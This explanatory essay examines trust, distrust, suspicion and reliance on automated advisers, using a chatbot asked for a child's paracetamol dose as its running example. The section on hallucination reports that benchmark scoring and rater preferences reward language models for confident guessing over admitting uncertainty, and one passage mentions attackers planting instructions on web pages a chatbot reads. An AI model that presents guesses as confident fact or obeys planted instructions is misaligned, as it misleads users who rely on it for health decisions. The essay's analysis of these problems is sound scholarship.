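# Trust, distrust and reliance on automated advisers that can be wrong

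## What is the difference between trusting an adviser and relying on it?

An automated adviser is a system that gives a person an answer, warning or recommendation, which the person can accept, check or reject. Cockpit alarms, satellite navigation, medical decision aids and chatbots are all examples, and all are sometimes wrong. Philosophers ask what trust is and when a person is right to give it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask when operators follow a machine's output and what happens if they follow it too readily or too seldom. Both fields use the word "trust", but they use it for different things.

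Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, and reliance is acting on its advice. A parent might ask a chatbot how many millilitres of paracetamol to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. Whether or not the parent trusts the chatbot as a source of doses, they still have to decide whether to measure out the amount it gives, compare it with the leaflet in the box first, or ignore it and ring a pharmacist. How good the chatbot is at giving doses doesn't depend on what the parent thinks of it. Philosophers call the qualities that make trust appropriate trustworthiness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* classes trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude.

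According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose account the encyclopedia adopts, relying on something happening means planning around the supposition that it will happen. A person can do that while doubting it. A parent with no leaflet and no open pharmacy, who gives the chatbot's dose with serious misgivings, relies on the chatbot but hardly trusts it. Another parent may trust the chatbot completely and never rely on it, because a nurse has already answered the question. Trust is also different from trustworthiness. A chatbot that gets every dose right is trustworthy at this task even if no parent believes it, and parents may well trust one that is wrong one time in ten.

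A person can have good evidence for trusting an adviser that is not trustworthy. The encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given the person's evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something trustworthy. A parent who has checked the chatbot's last thirty doses against the leaflet and found no mistakes has justified trust. If an update broke the chatbot's arithmetic overnight, the parent's trust this morning is still justified but no longer well-grounded.

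One correct answer is much weaker evidence of reliability than thirty. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test called Humanity's First Exam, which repeatedly asks a model easy questions (school arithmetic, basic reading, simple logic) and gives credit only if every answer is right. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 percent when one right answer in the series was enough. When every answer had to be right, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. It therefore made at least one mistake on roughly one in thirteen families of easy questions, and a user who asked only once could easily have missed it. The exam does not cover drug doses, so these results do not give an error rate for them.

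### Trusting an adviser, and trusting it with a task

Philosophers distinguish two-place trust, in which A trusts B, from three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do X. "I trust the chatbot" could express either, since the speaker may have left out what they trust it to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* traces the distinction to a 1960 paper by Horsburgh and illustrates it with a neighbour whom you trust to water a plant while you are away, but not to look after your daughter.

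Most philosophers in this literature take the three-place form (A trusts B to do X) as basic and derive the two-place form (A trusts B) from it. On Katherine Hawley's account, trusting someone with a task means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Trusting someone in general would then mean relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task, so the two-place form must come first. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love. Hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular service, and trust may be similar. A defender of the majority view can answer that trust differs from love in this respect, and the question remains open.

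For an automated adviser, the three-place form is more useful, whichever form is more basic. A chatbot may be excellent at rewording a letter and poor at paediatric doses, so whether it is trustworthy depends on the task. Users can still have two-place trust, though. Someone who has had good results with letters and recipes can become confident in the chatbot generally and trust it on doses, even though those results have almost no bearing on doses. Such trust lacks what human-factors researchers call functional specificity, which is high when a person trusts a particular function or mode of a machine instead of the machine as a whole.

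### Trust as an attitude towards automation

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave human factors its standard definition of trust, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed by a failure. An agent can be a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on the individual's behalf. The question of trust arises only when someone depends on the machine for something. The dose question meets each condition, because the parent depends on the chatbot for part of a goal, cannot be sure that the figure is right, and has a child who will suffer if it is wrong.

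Lee and See called trust an "attitude" to resolve inconsistencies in earlier definitions. Some psychologists had defined trust as an expectation. Others had defined it as a willingness to act, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose much-cited 1995 definition describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. A few had equated trust with the resulting state of risk. Lee and See distinguished these ideas using Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. The parent believes that the chatbot gave the right dose last time, so looks on it favourably, intends to use its figure, and finally fills the syringe.

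A person can trust an adviser without relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. Researchers therefore have reason to keep trust and reliance separate in experiments. If a researcher defined trust as use, every pilot who switched off the autopilot would count as having lost trust in it, even one who just wanted to fly manually. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. They also concede that they simplify by treating reliance as all or nothing, since people often rely on a machine to varying degrees.

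### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted the ways people deal with automation into four kinds, and later researchers adopted their terms. Use, the neutral term, means an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. A pilot who engages the autopilot for the cruise and disengages it to land by hand is using automation in this sense. Trust, workload and perceived risk all influence these choices, but they interact, and individuals differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought use hard to predict.

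Misuse here means overreliance. It doesn't imply bad intent, whereas in current discussions of AI "misuse" often means using a system to do harm. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Disuse means neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the most common cause of disuse is false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

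Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function, or impose automation on staff, without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. On January 6, 1996, a Washington subway train failed to stop at Shady Grove station in Maryland. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account of the crash, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111* (1996), the train ran about 470 feet into the yard beyond the platform and struck an empty train, killing the operator. Parasuraman and Riley classify the accident as abuse because management had a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather. Under such a policy, an operator's trust or distrust hardly matters, since the operator has no choice about relying on the automation.

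The categories apply fairly well to the chatbot. A parent who gives a wrong dose because the chatbot supplied it has misused it, and rejecting a correct figure and guessing instead is disuse. A clinic that ordered its nurses to take doses from a chatbot and left them no time to check would be abusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley also observe that abuse leads to misuse and disuse. Nurses in that clinic might stop looking at the figures critically, or might quietly stop using the tool.

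### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

Chatbots have a less familiar fault than a broken navigation system or a false alarm. They produce false or invented statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same assured prose as true ones. A chatbot runs on a language model, which is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why this training alone produces falsehoods, even if the text contains none. The model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur everywhere, but there is no pattern from which it could learn a stranger's birthday. If the text does not contain the date, the model can still complete the sentence with one, and any date will look plausible.

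Any language model can be turned into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. Where the data give no way to tell true from false, the classifier must often be wrong, and so must the model. In a simplified setting, they also show that the hallucination rate after this first stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. By the same reasoning, the model should be fairly reliable on the usual adult dose of paracetamol,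 and much less reliable on the dose of a seldom-used drug for a premature baby.

Later stages of training reduce these errors, but the usual scoring encourages models to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. This also encourages guessing, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

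Whether hallucination can ever disappear depends partly on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. These claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, while OpenAI counts only false statements, and "I don't know" is not a false statement. The same survey of the subject cites evidence that larger models' probabilities track their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a model's uncertainty is not wholly hidden. But a parent reading a dose in a chat window usually sees only the text, and how well it is written is a poor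 guide to whether the dose is right.

### How two fields came to share a word

Philosophers took trust between people as their model, and many start from what happens when it fails. Moral philosopher Annette Baier observed that a person whose trust fails may feel betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied on a thing can only be disappointed. A person whose alarm clock does not ring, for example, has not been betrayed. Most philosophers therefore see trust as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is. Karen Jones applied this to machines in 1996, writing that machinery "can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

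Human-factors researchers wanted to know why one operator switched on a controller that another left off, which the machine's reliability did not fully explain. Social psychologists already had ways to study how people come to depend on one another, and in the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might play the same part between people and automation as it does between people. Laboratory studies from the 1980s onwards supported him, finding that people tended to rely on automation they trusted and reject automation they did not. Lee and See also drew on evidence that people respond to computers socially. In one line of work, software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to users with dominant personalities, while more tentative wording appealed to submissive ones.

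So when a human-factors study reports that pilots trust an autopilot, it describes an attitude that helps predict what they will do with the controls. A philosopher can accept this finding and still say that nobody can trust an autopilot, because the philosopher is asking whether the autopilot could let the pilots down as a colleague could. Some philosophers allow both uses of "trust". Faulkner, for instance, recognises a "predictive" kind, which is reliance together with a belief that the other party will perform. This is close to what Lee and See had in mind.

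## How do trust, distrust and suspicion differ?

Philosophers have disagreed for forty years about what turns reliance into trust. Annette Baier proposed goodwill, Karen Jones proposed optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, and Katherine Hawley proposed a belief that the other person has a commitment. These accounts give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose a parent rings a pharmacist at night, asks how much paracetamol to give a child, and gives that amount. Another parent, waiting in the shop, overhears the answer and gives the same amount to a child of the same weight. Both parents rely on the pharmacist, but it is less clear that both trust her.

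### What trust adds to reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting someone from relying on their habits, fears or self-interest. To trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you. Trusting them leaves them able to harm something you care about, so Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, are her example of reliance without trust. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

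The parent on the phone trusts the pharmacist with a child's health and counts on her to care about it. If she made up a figure to end the call, the parent could reasonably feel betrayed. A parent who thought she was careful only because she feared losing her licence would be relying on her without trusting her. The parent listening in the shop is harder to classify. The pharmacist doesn't know that anyone but the caller is listening, so this parent seems rather like one of Kant's neighbours, although Baier allows that we can trust people who don't know we trust them.

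Goodwill does not seem to be enough for trust. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Baier herself described a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken on more than the parents left to him. Goodwill is not clearly necessary either, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well.

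On Jones's early account, published in 1996, trust still requires optimism about someone's goodwill, but it also requires optimism about their competence and an expectation that they will be moved favourably by the thought that you are counting on them. The competence condition rules out trusting a kind pharmacist who you think cannot do the arithmetic. The expectation makes it clearer that the eavesdropper is not trusting the pharmacist, since the eavesdropper has no reason to expect a response from someone unaware of the need. Jones also held that optimism affects how people interpret evidence, writing that it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the pharmacist goes quiet, a trusting parent assumes that she is looking up the dose, while a less trusting one wonders whether she is guessing.

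She later gave up this account because she could not find a workable meaning for "goodwill". If it means friendly feeling, many trustworthy people lack it. If it also covers conscientiousness and similar motives, it becomes, in her words, a "meaningless catchall".

On Hawley's account, trust depends on the pharmacist's commitment to giving the right dose, whatever her motives for keeping it. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and can come with a job. The pharmacist who is careful only to keep her licence is therefore trustworthy about doses, because she does what she is committed to doing. The eavesdropper can trust her too. In Hawley's own parallel, a parent drinks several glasses of wine at home because a friend has promised the daughter a lift back from a party. The parent trusts the friend to keep that promise, even though the friend made it only to the daughter. Without a commitment,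 there is only reliance. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you plan to eat the leftovers, the colleague owes you no apology on the day they finish it.

Andrew Kirton has objected that people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. His central example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty. This is a good counterexample, but an unusual one. When someone seeks advice from a professional, the commitment is normally to give good advice, and we can apply Hawley's account without knowing the adviser's motives. It also explains distrust better than the goodwill accounts do. People distrust those who are merely careless,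 but if trust were reliance on goodwill, distrust should involve expecting ill will.

### Distrust and the middle ground

Hawley defines distrusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it, but not relying on them to meet it. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them about it, because they never made a commitment to buy any. If they turned up with a bottle, she would have nothing to apologise for. By contrast, Jason D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust* (2020) that someone who wrongly distrusted a person may well owe them an apology, because distrusting people involves thinking badly of them. A parent who doesn't ring the pharmacist because the leaflet is to hand is simply not relying on her, whereas a parent who rings a different pharmacist because this one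 makes figures up distrusts her.

The definition still counts too many people as distrustful. In an example from *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017), Ethel is going on holiday and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Ethel then gives the job to Alistair instead, because he has had personal problems and would benefit from getting out of the house. She believes that Alice has a commitment and doesn't rely on her to meet it, but she doesn't distrust Alice at all. Tallant therefore adds the condition that the person must withhold reliance because they have reservations about whether the other can be relied on.

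That repair works for Ethel but not for D'Cruz's example of a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay, but he bought the insurance because he strongly doubts that they will. It seems odd to say that he distrusts them, since he would make money if they defaulted. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to another person as a threat. In earlier work he described it as a tendency to withdraw from reliance on people one sees as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. Because this description includes incompetence, a person can distrust an adviser without attributing bad intentions to it.

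People sometimes neither trust nor distrust someone. Philosophers call trust and distrust contraries, meaning that both cannot hold at once but both can be absent, just as a wall cannot be both black and white but may be green. Edna Ullmann-Margalit held that nobody can trust and distrust the same person about the same matter at the same time, but that a person can be "suspended between" the two. D'Cruz says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning, because he knows nothing about how good they are at it. Most people neither trust nor distrust a chatbot when they first open it.

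Hawley gives another reason why neither trust nor distrust may be appropriate. In Hawley's example, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. One may confidently predict that the other will not shoot, but it would be a mistake to trust or distrust him about this, since he has made no commitment to spare anyone's life. Whether software can have commitments is disputed. If it cannot, then on Hawley's account it is always a mistake to trust or distrust a chatbot, however much a user knows about its record.

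Paul Faulkner doubts that there is a middle ground between trust and distrust when trust is a general attitude towards a person, rather than trust to do a particular task. He argues that when people have taken someone's good conduct for granted and no longer can, they distrust that person. D'Cruz replies that this is true at most of trust that has broken down, and not even of all such cases. Suppose you learn that someone with a spotless record never had the option of being unreliable. The record is no longer evidence of trustworthiness, but you have learned nothing bad about the person. Similarly, a user may discover that a chatbot got a perfect score on a test whose answers were in its training text. The user then has one less reason to trust the chatbot, but no new reason to distrust it.

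Distrust is also harder than trust to confine to one task. A householder may trust an electrician with the wiring and have no view about their plumbing. But a householder who distrusts the electrician with the wiring probably does so because the electrician offered to do the job and seemed not to know their own limits. The householder then can't rely on the electrician to know their limits in plumbing either. This reasoning applies fairly well to a language model that gives false answers in the same assured prose as true ones. An invented reference is a reason to doubt the model's other references, and also evidence that its tone doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

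### Suspicion

Suspicion starts with a sign that something is wrong, and it makes people look for an explanation. A parent who rings the pharmacist and is told a dose twice as large as last month's may well become suspicious. The parent has not decided that the pharmacist is unreliable, but can no longer just accept what she says, and might wonder whether the syrup is a different strength or she misheard the child's weight. Someone in Ullmann-Margalit's middle ground, by contrast, may be relaxed because they have never had a reason to think about the matter.

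Morton Deutsch's early psychological paper *Trust and Suspicion* (1958) did not separate suspicion from distrust in this way. Deutsch called a person suspicious if they expected something harmful and acted to limit the damage. That person has already formed an expectation, and is close to what D'Cruz would call distrustful. In Deutsch's experiment, pairs of people played what is now called the prisoner's dilemma, in which both did fairly well if both cooperated, but a player who cooperated alone did badly. He told some players to care about their partner's winnings, some to think only of their own, and some to try to beat the partner. The first group mostly cooperated and the last mostly did not. The choices of players thinking only of their own winnings depended more on circumstances, such as whether they could communicate beforehand.

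Human-factors researchers later gave suspicion a more distinct meaning. In 2014 Philip Bobko, Alex Barelka and Leanne Hirshfield reviewed the existing work and applied it to information technology. They defined "state suspicion" as a temporary condition, as opposed to a suspicious personality, that combines uncertainty, extra mental activity (searching for more information or alternative explanations) and a perception that someone may intend harm. An operator whose screen shows figures that don't add up may merely be puzzled, but becomes suspicious on wondering whether an intruder has altered them. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey by Jörn Basel and Rolf Brühl that describes a similar idea. One model in the survey has a neutral zone between trust and distrust, in which people are suspicious and look for information about the other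 person's intentions.

Two parts of suspicion, uncertainty and the search for information, apply easily to a chatbot, but the third, perceived ill intent, usually does not. A language model can invent a birthday without anyone intending to mislead the user, and Paaßen and colleagues observe that reasons for distrusting AI typically arise where there are no bad intentions. Sometimes, though, people do try to manipulate the user. A company might pay for its medicine to appear in the answers, or an attacker might plant instructions on a web page that the chatbot reads. Suspicion in the full sense is then reasonable, but it is directed at the company or the attacker.

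Ruling out a bad motive is less reassuring with an automated adviser than with a person. If a parent suspects a pharmacist of pushing an expensive brand and learns that the pharmacist earns nothing from it, most of the worry goes away. Learning that a chatbot's developer is honest leaves the chance of a wrong dose about the same. Paaßen and colleagues doubt that the skills people use to detect dishonesty can play a major role with AI. A language model produces a made-up figure as smoothly as a correct one, without the nervous pause that may give away a person who is bluffing.

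The psychologist Yaacov Schul and colleagues offer a definition that fits machines better, although they meant it for distrust. They describe a state that arises when people feel they can't take appearances at face value, usually because of a conflict of interest but sometimes only because the situation seems abnormal. This definition doesn't require ill intent, so the parent who notices a doubled dose on a chatbot's screen can be suspicious in much the same sense as the parent on the phone. Both have noticed something odd and want to find out more before they fill the syringe.

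### One scale or two

Psychologists have often treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so that any loss of trust is a gain in distrust. In 1998 the organisational researchers Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies argued for two separate scales, each running from low to high. They defined distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". Peters and Visser (2023) explain in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that a person with low trust lacks hope and confidence, whereas one with high distrust is wary and vigilant. On this view, a person can have high trust and high distrust at the same time, and will then pursue the opportunities in a relationship while watching closely for trouble.

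*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses a chatbot to illustrate the four combinations of low or high trust with low or high distrust. Someone who has never used the chatbot has low trust and low distrust. After seeing it write good poems, a user may have high trust and low distrust, and may then wrongly believe what it says about scientific literature. A user who has mainly seen it invent references has low trust and high distrust, and may avoid it even for poems. The user in the best position has high trust and high distrust, and writes poems with the chatbot but always checks its references.

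This last user is consistent with Ullmann-Margalit's claim that trust and distrust exclude each other, because she was talking about a single matter, and the user trusts the chatbot about poems but distrusts it about references. This also makes the example weak evidence for two scales, since a single scale would describe the user well if researchers applied it separately to each task. The newcomer is better evidence, because someone who knows nothing about a chatbot's references and someone with mixed experience of them can both land near the middle of a single scale, despite their very different states of mind.

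The most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI is often scored in a way that hides the difference between weak feelings and conflicting ones. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general. People rate seven statements expressing trust and five expressing distrust, each from 1 to 7. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all twelve. A newcomer who answered 2 to every statement would score 3.7, and someone with strong, conflicting feelings who answered 6 to every statement would score 4.3. Jian, Bisantz and Drury thought a single score was justified because trust and distrust ratings had an almost perfect negative correlation in their data, between −0.95 and −0.96.

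Scharowski and colleagues tested whether that structure holds for AI. They recruited 1,500 US residents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,485 after checking the data. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system working properly and the other failing. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the failing one made mistakes such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, with the word "AI" in place of "system".

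The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the pattern of answers with the pattern one would expect if a given number of underlying attitudes had produced them. They used three common measures of fit:

| Measure of fit | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

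A model that treated trust and distrust as a single attitude failed on all three measures of fit. A model with a separate factor for each passed on two measures and did much better on the third, RMSEA, but still missed its cut-off by a wide margin. Two factors therefore fit the answers better than one, but not especially well. An earlier validation of the same questionnaire for automation, by Randall Spain and colleagues, also favoured two factors.

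Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of the original figure. Even this probably overstates the link, because the good videos both raised trust and lowered distrust. The reported averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same video. Trust was also more strongly correlated with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust was (−0.17), while distrust was more strongly correlated with negative feelings.

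The result is less conclusive because all the questionnaire's trust statements are worded positively and all its distrust statements negatively. Some people misread or skim negative statements, and this alone can make those statements form a separate factor. Researchers have found such artefacts in questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that their study does not settle whether trust and distrust are separate. They recommend reporting two scores, which seems right either way, since a researcher can combine two scores later but cannot recover them from an average. Their participants also only watched videos, so the study can't show whether distrust is a better predictor of what users do than low trust is.

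People discussing AI in their own words seem to express both attitudes too. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) studied about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from late 2022 to mid-2025. People recruited through Prolific labelled a sample as showing trust, distrust, both or neither, and the researchers then trained and prompted language models to label the rest. Trust was modestly more common than distrust. But the human labellers agreed with one another only moderately, even with a codebook, and a post that expresses both attitudes may be about two different tasks.

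### Healthy distrust and its costs

Peters and Visser think the distinction matters when designers try to correct overtrust, where a user believes a chatbot too readily. Lowering the user's trust makes them rely on the chatbot less, even when its answers are right. The user needs a way to spot reasons not to rely on a particular answer. Peters and Visser therefore propose adding "a healthy amount of distrust" to a sufficient level of trust, so that the user is wary of individual outputs without rejecting the system.

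Some experiments support the idea that distrust improves thinking. In studies by Ann-Christin Posten and Francesca Gino, people in a distrustful frame of mind remembered more than others, perhaps because they focused on differences rather than similarities. In one of the studies, trusting participants accepted more misinformation. Schul and colleagues found that distrustful people did better in unusual environments, where routine strategies are less helpful. Other experiments linked suspicion or distrust with greater creativity and a weaker tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character alone.

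None of this shows that distrustful users can tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. The psychologist Ruth Mayo, whose work underlies much of this research, calls the distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it also leads people to disbelieve things that are true. She recommends judging whether a statement is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, which is closer to suspicion than to distrust. Pausing to do this helps only people who already know something about the subject. For example, a parent can notice that a dose is outside the usual range only if they know that range.

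Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" more broadly, for a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. In their example, a health insurer uses a scoring system to predict illnesses and set premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system as accurate and fair, a customer can have good reason to distrust its use, because the insurer gains by overestimating risk. No improvement to the software would remove that reason. The customer's distrust is directed at the insurer, which has interests of its own, so the ordinary account of distrust between people applies with little adjustment.

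Paaßen and colleagues set out several objections to healthy distrust. It has to rest on something the person trusts more, such as their own clinical experience or a press report about biased systems, and many people have nothing suitable. Those who do may be unable to act on their distrust because an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. Distrust may also delay technology that would have done some good. Paaßen and colleagues accept this last objection but think the delay is justified for many current uses, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Their answer is reasonable for systems used by insurers and welfare offices, but less persuasive for a parent with a sick child and a chatbot that happens to be right.

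Distrusting a trustworthy person is an insult, and it can be self-fulfilling, since people who can do nothing to earn trust have less reason to try. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote of looking over his shoulder for whatever had alarmed a white passer-by and realising that it was himself. A chatbot has no social standing to lose, and a user's doubts do not reduce its motivation. If a user wrongly distrusts it, the harm is mainly to the user, who misses out on correct answers.

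Other features of distrust between people carry over to machines, because they depend on the person who distrusts. Jones points out that distrust can persist after the belief behind it has gone, so someone who believes an adviser is reliable may still be too anxious to rely on it. Distrust also spreads from its original target to others nearby, as when one notorious error puts a person off every chatbot. And distrustful people tend to interpret even good conduct as misleading, so their distrust is hard to correct. Distrust of a machine can go uncorrected for an even simpler reason, which is that a user who gives up on a chatbot after one bad answer doesn't see its later answers, including any that would have been good evidence for trusting it again.

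## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI called for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, as well as the companies that build AI systems and the institutions that use them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, agrees that the companies and institutions matter but denies that the technology is the kind of thing anyone can trust. A passenger can rely on a self-driving car, and may be wise to, but Ryan would not call that trust.

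### The sceptics' argument

Several philosophers have argued along these lines. They disagree about details, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. People who trust someone, and do not merely rely on them, count on the other party's goodwill, commitment or readiness to respond to being trusted.
2. Current AI systems have no goodwill, make no commitments, and are not moved by the thought that someone is counting on them.
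3. So people can rely on current AI systems, but it is a mistake to trust them.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever their motives. On the affective account, the person trusting also expects goodwill, and on the normative account, they also expect the other party to do what they ought to do. All three accounts require the person to have confidence in the other party, believe they are competent, and be vulnerable if things go wrong. The passenger in the self-driving car can meet these conditions. But a car has no motives, so it cannot satisfy the affective or normative account, and Ryan thinks the rational account describes only reliance.

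That last step depends entirely on the first premise. Someone who thinks trust is just a well-founded expectation of good performance will reply that Ryan has shown only that the car lacks goodwill, which nobody disputed. Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't mention motives either.

Joshua Hatherley, also writing in 2020, applied the argument to medicine. He held that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that handing diagnosis, prognosis and treatment decisions to it would put patients' trust in doctors at risk. His worry about doctors does not depend on what "trust" means, because a very reliable diagnostic system could draw patients away from their doctors whether we say they trust it or only rely on it.

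The philosopher Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, defends the first premise by arguing that trust has a function that is absent when people deal with AI. As Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, this function is that people can motivate others by trusting them. If a parent tells a pharmacist "I'm counting on you", the pharmacist has a new reason to check the dose twice. By trusting her, the parent accepts their dependence on her and also does something about it. Typing the same words to a chatbot may change its reply, but on Al's view the words cannot give the chatbot a reason to be careful.

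The second premise is about what current systems are like. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, support it with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory of norms. On their view, a morally trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons, and to do that it must either feel the pull of a norm or understand it as a norm. They argue that AI feels nothing, because emotion involves regulating a body that has to stay alive. They also say that current AI cannot understand a norm as a norm, because this requires being able to think of one's own representations as possibly wrong. This claim needs more support than they give it, because chatbots can discuss at length whether a norm is mistaken. Dorsch and Deroy allow that a future system might meet the condition. Ryan limits his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, which is not a good description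 of a chatbot that drafts letters and answers medical questions.

Even if both premises are true, they do not show that nobody trusts machines. Victims of a confidence trickster trust him although he has no goodwill towards them. Similarly, a parent who falsely believes that a chatbot cares about the child may well trust it on that basis. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, separates the claim that we cannot trust AI from the claim that we should not. The sceptics' argument supports a claim between these two, that trust in a machine always involves a mistake about what the machine is.

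### The climber's rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen denies that all trust involves beliefs about motives. A novice climber tests the rope, puts a little weight on it, and keeps telling themselves that it will hold. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Both rely on the rope, since nothing else will stop a fall, but Nguyen says that only the experienced climber fully trusts it.

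Someone who trusts a thing may have no more evidence that it works than someone who only relies on it. Beginning climbers often know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still can't stop worrying. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, again and again, until falling bores them and they no longer wonder whether the rope will hold.

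Nguyen defines trusting X to do something as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will" do it. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that X will perform and to resist reopening the question, though strong enough evidence can overcome both dispositions. One uneven paving stone does not end a walker's trust in the pavement, but an earthquake may end their trust in the ground for weeks, even though they still have to stand on it. Nguyen treats distrust as continuing to question something, as a walker does on ice. Between trust and distrust is a neutral state in which a person neither looks for problems nor resists thinking about them.

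The account also has to explain betrayal, which Baier associated with trust, not mere reliance. Nguyen points out that people speak of being betrayed by their own memory or hands, which have no goodwill to withdraw. He thinks they react this way because part of their own functioning has failed. The same can happen with things outside the body. A person whose bookshelf collapses is annoyed, but a driver whose steering fails reacts much more sharply, because the steering had become part of how they act.

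A sceptic can reply that this is shock, not betrayal, since neither the rope nor the steering has wronged anyone. Nguyen largely agrees. He does not think objects deserve moral criticism, and he describes the reaction as alienation, which he calls a type of betrayal "or at least close neighbor". He also does not want to replace the accounts based on goodwill or commitment, which he thinks describe a different form of trust from the one he describes. He therefore does not dispute the sceptics' first premise for trust between people, but he denies that it covers everything we call trust.

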